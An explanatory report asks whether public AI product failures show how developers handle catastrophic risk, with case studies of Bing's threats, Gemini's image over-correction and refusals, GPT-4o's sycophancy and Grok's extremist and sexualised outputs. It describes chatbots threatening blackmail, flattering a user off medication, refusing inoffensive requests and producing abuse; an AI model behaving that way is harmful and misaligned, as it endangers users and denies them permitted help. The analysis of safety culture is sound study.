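# Do visible AI product failures reveal how a developer handles catastrophic risk?

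## What are product failures and catastrophic-risk culture?

In early February 2023, Microsoft gave a limited group of users access to a new version of its search engine Bing, which included a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's technology. Within about a week, users were accusing the chatbot of sending "unhinged" messages (Fortune, 2023). TIME's *The New AI-Powered Bing Is Threatening Users. That's No Laughing Matter* reported that the chatbot told a German student, Marvin von Hagen, that he was a potential threat to it, and wrote to the philosopher Seth Lazar, "I can blackmail you, I can threaten you, I can hack you".

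Some observers took the episode as a warning about where AI was heading, while others drew a conclusion about the company. In *What Bing's chatbot can tell us about AI risk*, the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours called Bing a good example of a large corporation failing to test an AI product properly before release. It is easy to infer from this, though 80,000 Hours did not, that a company that releases a chatbot in that state cannot be trusted with systems that could kill people. The question is when, if ever, a product's failures show an outsider anything about how its developer handles the gravest dangers.

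A visible product failure is unwanted behaviour by a released AI product that people outside the company can see, such as threats, offensive output or flattery that endangers the user. Misbehaviour in a company's private tests does not count, even if it is more alarming. The entry on Bing in the AI Incident Database, a public archive of harms from AI systems, includes Lazar's own post and several press articles, so the public did not depend on Microsoft to disclose the failure.

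Catastrophic risk is the risk that an AI system causes or enables mass casualties, or that humans lose control of it. The State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), a law on the most powerful AI models, puts numbers on the idea. It covers foreseeable and material risks that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a certain type:

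- the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- it evades the control of its developer or user.

The message to Lazar mentioned blackmail, a form of extortion, which is on California's list. But the chatbot had little means of carrying it out, and its target was one person. 80,000 Hours judged that Bing was not particularly dangerous because any harmful information it gave out was easy to find elsewhere on the internet. California's definition also excludes such information.

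### Safety culture

An advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) introduced the term "safety culture" in a 1986 report on the Chernobyl accident, and people in the nuclear industry used it for some years without agreeing on its meaning. The group defined it in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991) as the traits and attitudes, in organisations and the people who work there, which ensure that nuclear plant safety issues get, "as an overriding priority", the attention their importance calls for. "Overriding" means that safety comes first when it conflicts with production or the project schedule. In AI, safety culture is the shared priorities and habits that decide how an organisation treats danger when safety conflicts with speed or profit.

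The advisory group expected every operator to reply that it already did all of this, so it looked for a way to check. It argued that attitudes are intangible but lead to tangible signs, which an assessor can use to test the attitudes. Anyone who judges a developer by its chatbot is relying on the same idea. But the IAEA's assessors could look at a plant's working environment, the attitudes of its staff and its safety record, while a member of the public can look only at the chatbot.

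The psychologist Edgar Schein gave the standard account of why such signs are hard to read. Schein (2010), in *Organizational Culture and Leadership*, divided culture into three levels:

- **Artifacts** are whatever an observer can see, hear or feel, including a group's products, its technology and its members' behaviour.
- **Espoused beliefs and values** are what the group professes: its goals, principles and ideals.
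- **Basic underlying assumptions** are beliefs that members take so much for granted that they no longer debate them. These are what actually guide conduct.

The IAEA's *Safety culture in nuclear installations* (2002) applied the scheme to safety. Its examples include the use of safety equipment as an artifact, "Safety is the top priority" as an espoused value, and "Risks have to be taken to achieve targets" as a basic assumption. An organisation could easily hold that value and that assumption at the same time.

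A product failure belongs to the level of artifacts, and Schein's main warning about artifacts is that they are easy to observe and very difficult to decipher. The Egyptians and the Mayans both built pyramids, but the Egyptian ones were tombs and the Mayan ones were temples as well as tombs, which an observer could not tell from the buildings alone. Schein thought it "especially dangerous" to infer assumptions from artifacts alone, because observers project their own reactions onto them. Someone who associates informality with not working will call a relaxed office inefficient. Likewise, an observer who already distrusts Microsoft will see recklessness in Bing's threats, while one who has worked in software may see a buggy early release.

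A company's professed values are not obviously a better guide. Schein describes how Hewlett-Packard celebrated teamwork and consensus while engineers in its computer division found that they had to be competitive and political to get ahead. The same gap between professed values and practice can affect assessments of AI developers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades companies on their published safety rules, gave one company 75% for having a strong risk culture because its document mentions embedding risk-aware practices in daily work. That score reflects the company's espoused values and doesn't establish whether its engineers work that way.

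The deepest level of culture matters most in an emergency. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on what AI developers could learn from industrial disasters, describes culture as what makes a safety action available and legitimate, as when a junior pilot feels entitled to override a senior one. The equivalent at an AI developer might be a tester who finds something alarming two days before a launch. Whether the tester can delay the launch, and whether colleagues would think that normal, is part of the developer's catastrophic-risk care, meaning the effort and discipline it applies to catastrophic risk in practice, as distinct from what it publishes on the subject.

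A developer may not have a single safety culture. Schein (2014), in *National and Occupational Culture Factors in Safety Culture*, argued that every organisation contains at least three subcultures: executives, who focus mostly on finances; engineers, who want to design human error out of the system; and operators, who deal with surprises. Each has its own assumptions about safety, and Schein found it "dubious" to attribute one set of assumptions to a whole organisation. If he is right, the people who ship a chatbot and the people who test whether it will help with biological weapons could have quite different habits, even at the same firm.

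### How developers build and test a chatbot

A chatbot starts out as a large language model, a program that learns from an enormous body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Such a model makes a poor assistant, so developers fine-tune it, which means training it further on material that shows the behaviour they want. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people mark the model's answers as good or bad, and the training makes good answers more likely. 80,000 Hours thought that Bing had gone wrong somewhere in fine-tuning.

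The developer also writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. Von Hagen got Bing to reveal what looked like its instructions some days before it called him a threat. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publishes the system prompts of its chat products (Willison, 2024). Editing a system prompt is much quicker than retraining a model, so a careless edit can change a product's behaviour almost at once.

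Before releasing a model, developers use red-teaming to deliberately search for inputs that make it misbehave or that would let someone misuse it. A dangerous-capability evaluation is narrower and tests whether a model can help with severe harm, such as a biological weapon or a major cyberattack. The distinction matters for judging product failures because a chatbot can be dangerous even if it is polite, and Bing's was more or less harmless despite being rude.

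Developers publish two kinds of document about this work. A system card, or model card, reports on one model's testing, dangers and safeguards. A safety framework sets out which dangerous capabilities the developer tests for and what it will do when a model has them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, these frameworks typically consist of if-then commitments, in which the developer takes certain measures if a model reaches a certain threshold. California now requires developers to write a framework and comply with it if they have annual revenue above $500 million and train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations.

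### The technology and the organisation

A failure like Bing's can be evidence for two claims: that developers cannot reliably control what their models do, and that this particular developer was careless. If the state of the technology fully explains the failure, every developer is in the same position, and the failure is no reason to trust Microsoft less than its rivals. Only the claim about carelessness distinguishes one developer from another, which people need to do when deciding whom to trust with more dangerous systems.

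In practice the two overlap, as in a February 2023 post by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, titled *What does Bing Chat tell us about AI risk?* He wrote it while the story was still fresh, relying on tweets and articles because he had no access to the chatbot. Much of the post was reassuring. He guessed that Bing was acting out a kind of story from its training data, and that it had received less of the training that makes chatbots polite, which might be simple to fix. He saw no risk of a global catastrophe from Bing itself.

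Karnofsky was troubled that he had to guess why Bing behaved as it did. Nobody had explained it clearly, which he called "central, and disturbing". Companies spend huge sums on training a model, find that it is polite or hostile, good or bad at mathematics, and can only speculate about why. This limitation of the technology would affect even the most conscientious developer. A few lines later, Karnofsky turned to how companies behave. He warned that if attitudes and market dynamics stay as they are, far more powerful systems could end up "rushed to customers in a mad dash to capture market share". This warning is about the whole industry and does not single out Microsoft.

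Karnofsky also expected Bing to become less strange, since changing an AI's behaviour is straightforward, and added that the change "might even provide false reassurance". He was worried about the technology, because Microsoft could train the threats away without understanding the model any better. The same worry applies to organisations, though Karnofsky did not spell this out. A company can fix an embarrassing output without fixing the process that let it through. A period without incidents after the fix is therefore weak evidence that the company understands its model better or has improved its process.

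Comparing products that share a technology helps separate the two claims. Karnofsky noted that Bing acted much more strangely than ChatGPT, although both used OpenAI's technology. This suggests that the difference came from something people did, or failed to do, in turning the model into a product, but it doesn't show that they were careless. 80,000 Hours listed several possible causes, including pressure inside Microsoft to ship before Google, poor communication between Microsoft and OpenAI, and complications from Microsoft's technical requirements. Of these, the pressure to ship most resembles a weak safety culture. Poor communication might also be a sign of one, depending on what the two companies failed to tell each other.

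### The carry-over view and the divergence view

Even if Bing's threats were partly the result of carelessness, people disagree about what follows. On the carry-over view, carelessness visible in products is evidence of carelessness about catastrophic risk, because the same leaders, deadlines and habits shape both. A company that is careless in testing its chatbot will therefore probably be careless elsewhere.

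On the divergence view, a developer's product quality is a poor guide to its care over catastrophic risk, because the two depend on different people, incentives and processes. 80,000 Hours came close to this position when it compared Bing to a famously buggy video game and guessed that companies have stronger incentives to be careful as their systems become more dangerous. But it conceded that companies in a race may deploy systems before they are ready, which would be especially worrying if one of them built a dangerous system without realising it.

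### Why outsiders look at products

The public mostly cannot inspect developers' catastrophic-risk work directly, so people draw conclusions about it from chatbots. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that users, insurers, investors and policymakers can see little of how leading developers build, evaluate and safeguard their systems. Most outside assessments rely on public information and publicly accessible products. Such information rarely includes the exact conditions of a test, or whether the company softened or withheld a bad result. Some developers let outside assessors see more, but usually under private contracts, and the developers can influence the timing and scope of the work and what the assessors publish.

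Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine how companies use their models internally, protect them from theft and make decisions about safety. All of these bear on catastrophic risk, but customers using a chatbot see none of them. A model can also do harm without becoming a product.

California's law makes only part of this public. Large developers must publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a new model, which may be in a system card, but they can redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They send their assessments of risks from internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, and the law exempts those reports from public-records requests. Product failures become public less systematically. Bing deleted its threats to Lazar after displaying them, but he had recorded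 his screen.

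## What happened in the best-known product failures?

Four cases come up repeatedly in arguments about how careful AI developers are. The oldest is Bing's threats. The others are Google's historically inaccurate images in February 2024, ChatGPT's flattery of users in April 2025, and a series of scandals at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, whose chatbot Grok answers users on his social network X. A product can go wrong in training, testing, the decision to release it, or a change made after release. Most of what outsiders know about which step failed comes from the companies, which have an interest in the answer, so it helps to compare their accounts with other evidence.

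### Bing Chat, February 2023

Microsoft opened the new Bing to people on a waiting list on February 7, 2023. Engadget's *Microsoft explains Bing's bizarre AI chat behavior* described a conversation in which the chatbot refused to list showings of the second *Avatar* film, insisting that it was still 2022, and called the user "unreasonable and stubborn" for disagreeing. A week after the launch, the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose chatted with it for two hours. It said its name was Sydney, told him it was in love with him, and tried to persuade him that he was unhappy in his marriage. The Times put the story on its front page. The threats to von Hagen and Lazar date from the same few days.

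Microsoft gave its first explanation in *The new Bing & Edge*, a mostly upbeat blog post about the first week of testing. It reported that 71% of testers had given the AI's answers a thumbs up and that the main weaknesses were in areas such as live sports scores. Further down, Microsoft conceded that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into replies outside its "designed tone". It suggested that long sessions can confuse the model about which question it is answering, and that the model sometimes mirrors the user's tone. The post does not mention threats, and Microsoft expected most users never to run into the problem, because it took a lot of prompting.

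The explanation fits how the product worked. According to Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023), a document on the company's safety measures, the system sent the model each new user message along with the recent conversation, a set of standing instructions and the top web search results. The model then produced a reply that fitted all of this text, which after a long quarrel consisted mostly of the quarrel. Mikhail Parakhin, the Microsoft executive in charge of Bing, wrote on Twitter that when users kept up rude or strange statements for many turns, the model lost track of who had written what and began to predict the user's next message instead of answering. The search results also mattered. Bing threatened von Hagen after a web search turned up his posts about its instructions.

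Ten days after the launch, Microsoft limited conversations to 5 turns per session and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and one reply. After five turns, the user had to clear the conversation. Microsoft noted that only about 1% of conversations ran to 50 messages or more, so the limit would inconvenience few people. Parakhin admitted it was not the best solution, "just the fastest". Microsoft soon raised the limit to six turns and added a switch between "Precise", "Balanced" and "Creative" replies, then relaxed the limit further over the following months. The chatbot also began to end conversations when users asked about its feelings or about Sydney.

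#### What Microsoft could have known

Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". They had already turned up outside the lab, however. As Mollman (2023), in *'You are irrelevant and doomed'*, reported, a user in India named Deepa Gupta had posted on Microsoft's own support forum on November 23, 2022, about a Microsoft chatbot called Sydney that "became rude" when compared to a robot. When Gupta threatened to report it, the chatbot allegedly replied that nobody would listen, and that Gupta was "irrelevant and doomed". Fortune, which published Mollman's article, could not confirm that the replies were authentic, though they closely resemble what Roose and others saw three months later. Microsoft did confirm that Sydney was a precursor of the new Bing and that it had begun testing the feature in India in late 2020,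 using earlier models. (A later test there, of GPT-4, went ahead without approval from the Deployment Safety Board, the joint Microsoft and OpenAI body set up to review powerful models before release.)

The complaint doesn't seem to have reached anyone who could act on it. Semafor found that a second user had written on the forum that the bot needed to be "removed or fixed completely", and that the customer service representative who replied was not sure whether the post was about Bing. Parakhin wrote that Sydney had run in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type", though he later acknowledged that his team had missed some cases. Semafor's reporter excused executives for not reading a few forum posts, but thought they should have expected a chatbot to misbehave when users provoked it. Microsoft had already seen this happen in 2016, when it released a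 Twitter chatbot called Tay and took it down in less than a day, after users had provoked it into posting racist abuse.

Microsoft had done a fair amount of testing. Its safety document describes red-teaming of GPT-4 with OpenAI from the late summer of 2022, then several rounds of red-teaming on Bing itself. Microsoft's engineers also had a model simulate users in large numbers of conversations with Bing, which GPT-4 then checked for harmful content. They tuned the checking guidelines until GPT-4's ratings mostly matched those of human reviewers. But these measurements focused on harmful content, unsupported factual claims and attempts to get around the rules. An ordinary user who argues with a search engine for two hours doesn't fit any of those categories very well, and the testing missed the kind of long conversation Kevin Roose had. Parakhin wrote that his team had concentrated on accuracy,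 security and the standard list of responsible-AI issues, that most people used only one to three turns, and that the team had only recently discovered the drift in long conversations.

#### A hurried GPT-4?

In February 2023, when Microsoft was still refusing to name the model behind Bing, Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer on AI, proposed an explanation for why Bing behaved so much worse than ChatGPT. Gwern guessed that the model was an early version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released, and that it had not gone through the training on human feedback that made ChatGPT so polite. Such training is slow and difficult, and ChatGPT had been out for only about ten weeks. Fine-tuning the model on sample conversations would have been much quicker.

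A model trained only on samples learns to imitate dialogue, so it will usually be polite while the user is polite. Once a conversation turns into a fight, the most likely continuation is more fighting, and the training doesn't penalize it. Each hostile reply then makes the next one more likely. According to Gwern, ChatGPT tended to recover from a bad turn because human raters had marked such replies down, while Bing got steadily worse. This escalation would also explain why a crude limit on conversation length worked as well as it did.

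Microsoft confirmed the first half of the guess. In March 2023 it disclosed that Bing had been running on "an early version" of GPT-4 for the previous five weeks, as Fortune (2023) reported. Microsoft did not say that it had skipped any training, so Gwern went too far in taking this as confirmation of the whole guess. At the launch, its head of responsible-AI engineering had mentioned that the company was working with OpenAI on "fine-tuning", a word that covers both methods. On March 1 Parakhin described the new tone switch as choosing between models with different fine-tuning and different training on human feedback, so at least some versions had received such training by then. The February version probably had not, but this is an inference.

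There is better evidence that Microsoft was in a hurry. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing* relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had warned Microsoft early in 2023 against putting GPT-4 into Bing without training it further. According to the Journal's unnamed sources, OpenAI said it would take time to reduce "inaccurate or bizarre responses", and Microsoft released the chatbot anyway. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, defended the launch in an interview with Wired published the same day. According to an account carried by HKCERT, Hong Kong's computer emergency response team, he said Microsoft had not launched Sydney on the first day he saw it, because it first had to "build a safety harness", and he suggested real users had to do the rest of the testing. If the Journal's sources are right, the training was unfinished,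 the tests missed long conversations, and Microsoft released the product against its supplier's advice.

### Gemini's image generator, February 2024

Google's failure a year later was nearly the opposite. In early February 2024, the company let its chatbot Gemini create images of people. Users who asked for historical scenes got Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and the chatbot apparently refused requests to draw white people, according to Gizmodo (2024). Morris (2024) reported in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* that critics, including Musk, were calling the company "woke". Google switched off the image feature on February 22, about three weeks after launching it.

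The next day Google published an unusually direct post-mortem. Its author was Prabhakar Raghavan, the senior vice president whose responsibilities included Google's search and advertising businesses. Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, called some of the images "inaccurate or even offensive" and apologised. He traced them to two errors in tuning, which Engadget's *Google explains why Gemini's image generation feature overcorrected for diversity* set out:

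- Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, but "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range".
- Over time, the model became "way more cautious" than Google intended and refused requests that were not offensive at all.

The first error came from Google's attempt to correct for the imbalances that image generators learn from pictures on the internet. Because of these imbalances, a request for a chief executive, for example, tends to produce a white man. Raghavan explained that someone who asks for a picture of football players or a person walking a dog may well want to see people of various kinds. But the tuning made no exception for requests such as a German soldier in 1943, where history determines most of what the picture should show. The second error caused the refusals.

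Google did not publish the exact mechanism. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at Hugging Face, told the Washington Post that such a system might add hidden words about ethnicity to the user's request, or generate more images than it needs and favour those showing people with darker skin. Either method would produce what users saw. Both are rules added on top of a model, and such a rule applies exactly as written, even in cases its author didn't anticipate.

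Raghavan denied that Google had wanted Gemini to refuse to depict any particular group or to create inaccurate historical images, and there is no good reason to doubt him. Google did intend Gemini to show a variety of people, but it is hard to see what the company would gain from an image of a Black Nazi soldier.

In his post, he says much less about why nobody noticed the problem before the launch. A tester checking how the product handled race and history would have tried Vikings, popes and the American founding fathers within an afternoon. Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, was blunter at a gathering in California in early March, saying that Google had "definitely messed up" and mostly blaming a lack of thorough testing. Brin was speaking informally and did not run the product, but his diagnosis fits the failure better than the tuning errors alone, because it explains how the faulty images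 those errors produced reached the public.

Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, wrote to staff on February 27 that some of Gemini's responses had offended users and shown bias, which he called "completely unacceptable". In the memo, which soon became public, he promised structural changes, updated product guidelines, "improved launch processes", and stronger evaluations and red-teaming. By promising to improve launch processes, he implicitly admitted that part of the fault lay in how Google decides that a product is ready.

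Android Authority's *Gemini's growing pains* (2024) reported that Google had promised not to restore images of people until it had significantly improved the feature. Raghavan declined to promise that Gemini would never again produce something embarrassing. Google began restoring the feature at the end of August 2024, six months after turning it off, with a new image model and at first only for paying users. The company said it had worked on its evaluations, red-teaming and product principles in the meantime. It continued to block photorealistic images of identifiable people and any images of minors.

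### GPT-4o's flattery, April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. Within a couple of days, users were posting screenshots of the chatbot's absurd praise. It congratulated one person on a plan to sell excrement on a stick. More worryingly, when another user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls, it replied that it was proud of them. Many of these users were testing how far the flattery would go, but a user in a real crisis could have received the same replies.

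Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, meaning that a model tells users what they want to hear rather than what is true or good for them. OpenAI later said that, besides flattering users, the updated model validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, and OpenAI acknowledged that many had begun to ask it for deeply personal advice.

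OpenAI reacted quickly. Sam Altman, its chief executive, admitted on X that the recent updates had made the model's personality too sycophantic and annoying. On the night of Sunday, April 27, the company changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day. It then published two post-mortems. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (April 29), is short and explains that OpenAI had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2), is much more informative, partly because it contradicts the impression that the problem was purely technical.

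During training, OpenAI rewarded the model using a combination of scores for each answer, known as reward signals, which covered things like correctness and helpfulness. For this update it added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and people tend to give a thumbs up to answers that agree with them. OpenAI concluded that the new signal, together with other changes that had each looked beneficial, had weakened the main signal holding sycophancy in check. It also suspected that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations made the flattery worse in some cases.

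OpenAI's tests did not catch the sycophancy. Before releasing an update, the company ran automated evaluations, checked for serious dangers, let a small number of users try the new version, and had experienced staff spend time talking to it. The automated evaluations looked good, and the trial users generally liked the new version, probably because it flattered them. OpenAI had no evaluation that tracked sycophancy before release, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time and its published rules for model behaviour prohibited sycophancy.

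None of the expert testers flagged sycophancy by name, but some reported that the model "felt" slightly off, mostly because of its tone and style. OpenAI was quite open about then having to choose between launching an update with good test results and holding it back because of a few people's impressions. It launched the update and later called this the wrong decision.

The testers felt uneasy but could not say why, so it would be too strong to say that OpenAI ignored a clear warning. A company that stopped every launch over a vague feeling would rarely launch anything. But OpenAI employed these people to notice problems that its metrics didn't capture, and the trial with users was unlikely to reveal this one because it measured the same thing that had gone wrong. The problem began in training, a gap in testing let it through, and OpenAI then decided to release the product.

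OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality, as reasons to block a launch even when the metrics looked good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, add sycophancy evaluations to its process, and invite some users to try new versions early. It promised to announce even small updates. It had not properly announced this one because it expected the change to be subtle.

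### Grok, May 2025 to early 2026

xAI's failures are harder to treat as one event. Three separate scandals hit Grok in about eight months, and others came before them. In February 2025, as 80,000 Hours' *MechaHitler* recounts in a detailed reconstruction, Grok produced answers naming Musk and Donald Trump as deserving the death penalty. xAI tried to stop this by adding a line to the system prompt. Two days later, users found another added instruction, which suppressed claims that Musk spread misinformation. One of xAI's co-founders blamed an employee who had made that change without asking. By then the company had got into the habit of steering Grok through its system prompt, which leaves the underlying model as it was.

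#### "White genocide", May 2025

On May 14, 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a false claim popular on the far right, in replies to users who had asked about unrelated topics such as baseball. Musk, who grew up in South Africa, had been promoting the subject himself. The next day, xAI announced that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's system prompt early on May 14, directing it to give a particular answer on a political topic. xAI said that the change broke company policy and that whoever made it had bypassed the normal review of prompt changes. It did not name the person.

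The failure was in xAI's control over changes to a live product, not in the model's training or pre-release testing. Grok did roughly what the instruction told it to, though clumsily. To address this, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, prevent employees from changing them without review, and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. It began publishing the prompts. The other two promises were first seriously tested eight weeks later.

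NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* reports that Grok also engaged in Holocaust denial that May, and that xAI blamed the same modification. It is less obvious how an instruction about South Africa would cause Holocaust denial, so xAI's explanation may cover only part of what users saw.

#### "MechaHitler", July 2025

The July episode lasted 16 hours. According to 80,000 Hours' reconstruction, at about 11 p.m. California time on July 7, an engineer changed Grok's live code, which unintentionally caused the system to start sending the chatbot old instructions that xAI had shelved. Nobody at the company noticed that night, but users in Poland did the next morning, when Grok joined in with crude abuse of their politicians. At about 8 a.m. in California, a troll account with a Jewish-sounding surname posted a callous message about white children, and when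 users tagged Grok, it replied with an antisemitic meme about the name. Others then competed to see what they could get it to say. Grok named Adolf Hitler as the best person to deal with the supposed problem, began calling itself "MechaHitler" and wrote violent sexual fantasies about Will Stancil, a left-wing commentator. xAI turned off Grok's text replies at 3:13 p.m.

Accounts of the cause changed over the week. NPR, reporting as the story developed, pointed to an update from the previous weekend, when xAI publicly added a line to Grok's system prompt telling it not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if they were well substantiated. xAI removed the line on the Tuesday of the scandal, and most observers concluded that it had been the cause. A few days later xAI apologised and instead blamed the shelved instructions. These told Grok, among other things, that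 it was "maximally based" (slang for being unafraid to offend), that it should not worry about upsetting the politically correct, and that it should match the tone of the post it was answering.

xAI's later account is the better supported of the two, even though it comes from the company. The public line had been in place since the weekend, and Grok was still giving its usual neutral answers on Monday. The shift came only after the Monday night change. An instruction to match the tone of a post would also explain why Grok treated extremists as it did while sometimes calling Hitler a genocidal monster when the same user followed up in another tone. 80,000 Hours suggests a further cause, which it offers as a possibility. Grok could search X for recent posts, and the posts that were spreading fastest that day were screenshots of Grok praising Hitler, so it may have been picking up its own worst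 replies and building on them.

The accident explains only part of the failure, though. Somebody at xAI had written the shelved instructions, presumably to make Grok more provocative, and the company's public statements that weekend pointed the same way. Musk had complained in June that Grok was repeating mainstream media and had promised to change it. xAI had been testing for months how impolite it could let Grok be, although it did not choose to have the chatbot praise Hitler. The round-the-clock monitoring it had promised in May also failed to detect the change overnight.

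Musk attributed the scandal to Grok being too compliant and too eager to please its users. xAI removed the old instructions, restructured the part of the system that had supplied them and published the new prompt. Musk then said that he had spent several hours trying to fix Grok's personality through the system prompt alone and had given up. xAI still launched its next model, Grok 4, on the evening of July 9 as scheduled. A Turkish court blocked some of Grok's content, Poland said that it would report xAI to the European Commission, and members of the US Congress jointly wrote to the company asking how the scandal had happened.

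#### Sexualised images, from December 2025

The third scandal began in late December 2025, when X gave users a simple way to have Grok edit any picture posted on the site. Many used it to show women in bikinis or transparent clothing without their consent, often by replying to a woman's own photograph, so that the result appeared publicly under her post. Some of the pictures showed children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that has fought X in court, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group is not neutral and its figures are extrapolations, but nobody has seriously disputed that the problem was very large.

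xAI's explanation was thinner than in May or July. It answered several journalists' questions with an automatic message accusing the "legacy media" of lying. Grok's own account posted apologies and wrote of lapses in safeguards, but it did so because users asked it to, which makes those posts worthless as a statement by the company. Musk wrote in January that he knew of no naked images of minors made by Grok, that Grok would refuse to make anything illegal, and that people might sometimes get around this by "adversarial hacking". He and X also warned that users who made illegal content would face consequences.

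A more likely explanation than hacking is that xAI had decided to allow a good deal of sexual content and had not set strict limits on pictures of real people. Most of the offending requests were short and plain, so hacking cannot be the main explanation. xAI had released an image and video generator with a "spicy" mode in August 2025, and Musk confirmed in January that Grok was supposed to allow some nudity of imaginary adults. CNN reported that Musk had objected internally to restrictions on the image generator in the weeks before the scandal, and that three members of xAI's small safety team had left around the same time. The company's first countermeasure also fits this explanation. On January 9, X restricted image generation through the Grok account to paying subscribers but did not stop the edits. It announced only on January 14, after a week of pressure from governments, that it would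 block all users from making edits that put real people into revealing clothing.

Even the new limits did not fully work. After they were in place, Reuters reporters uploaded photographs of themselves and colleagues and told Grok that the people shown had not consented. Grok produced sexualised images in 45 of the first 55 attempts.

Regulators reacted far more strongly than they had in July:

| Authority | Action in early 2026 |
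|---|---|
| Indonesia and Malaysia | Blocked Grok in January, then restored access within weeks after assurances from X |
| Ofcom, the UK communications regulator | Opened a formal investigation of X under the Online Safety Act on January 12 |
| California's attorney general | Opened an investigation on January 14 and sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter two days later |
| European Commission | Opened formal proceedings against X under the Digital Services Act on January 26 |
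| Paris prosecutors | Searched X's French offices on February 3 and summoned Musk for questioning, as part of a wider investigation that began in 2025 |
| UK and Irish data protection authorities | Opened inquiries in February into the use of people's personal data |

The Commission's case is the most relevant to which step failed, because the Commission is investigating whether X properly assessed the risks of Grok's features before introducing them in the European Union, as the law requires of very large platforms. It can fine a company in breach up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. Ofcom can fine up to 10%, but it is investigating X as a place where people share images. It said it was not investigating xAI over the separate Grok app, because of how British law then applied to chatbots. At the end of February 2026, none of these inquiries had led to a fine.

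### The cases by cause

Most of these failures had more than one cause, and some of them therefore appear in more than one row.

| Cause | Failures | Basis for the classification |
|---|---|---|
| Insufficient testing | Bing; Gemini; GPT-4o | Microsoft's tests missed long, hostile conversations; Brin blamed a lack of thorough testing; OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy |
| Over-correction | Gemini | Raghavan's account of tuning for variety that made no exception for history |
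| Overruled warning | GPT-4o; probably Bing | OpenAI admits launching despite its testers' unease; the warning to Microsoft rests on unnamed sources |
| Unreviewed change | Grok, May 2025; apparently Grok, July 2025 | xAI stated that someone evaded review in May; in July it described an accidental change but not what review, if any, took place |
| Deliberate permissiveness | Grok's sexualised images; in part Grok, July 2025 | The "spicy" mode and the slow, partial restrictions; the provocative instructions xAI had written for Grok |

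## How much should one failure change an observer's mind?

After each of these failures, some people concluded that the company behind it was careless. To judge how strongly a failure supports that conclusion, an observer needs to compare how likely it would be if the developer were careless with how likely it would be if the developer were careful. If nearly every careless developer eventually has a scandal, but most careful ones do too, a scandal is weak evidence of carelessness.

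Nobody has measured these probabilities for AI developers, so the figures in the worked examples below are invented. They only show how the reasoning works and which quantities matter most.

### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule is a basic theorem of probability about how to revise a belief when new evidence arrives. It is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 0.4 corresponds to odds of 0.4 to 0.6, or about 0.67. The rule is then a single multiplication:

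odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the developer is careless, divided by its probability if the developer is careful. When the ratio is 1, the evidence is equally likely either way, so the observer has no reason to change their mind.

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 0.4 chance that a certain developer is careless. Suppose also that a careless developer has a 0.8 chance of a headline failure within a year, and that even a careful one has a 0.5 chance because the technology is hard to control. If a failure makes the headlines that year, the likelihood ratio is 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6. The odds of carelessness rise from 0.67 to about 1.07, which raises the probability from 0.4 to about 0.52.

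In a hypothetical group of 100 developers, 40 are careless and 60 are careful. In a year, 32 of the careless developers and 30 of the careful ones have a headline failure. Of those 62 developers, 32, or 52%, are careless.

Now suppose the observer learns that staff had warned about the problem before the launch and that managers overruled them, roughly as happened with the uneasy testers at OpenAI. Say that a careless developer has a 0.3 chance of a failure like this in a year and a careful one only 0.05. The ratio is now 6, and the chance of carelessness rises from 0.4 to 0.8. (The 6 replaces the earlier 1.6. Multiplying the two would count the same failure twice.)

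| What happens in the year | Careless developers (of 40) | Careful developers (of 60) | Chance that such a developer is careless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any headline failure | 32 | 30 | 0.52 |
| Failure after an overruled warning | 12 | 3 | 0.80 |
| Failure without an overruled warning | 20 | 27 | 0.43 |
| No headline failure | 8 | 30 | 0.21 |

An observer who learns that nobody overruled a warning ends up at 0.43, almost back where they started. So the details of a failure are much more informative than the headline, and they can count for or against the developer.

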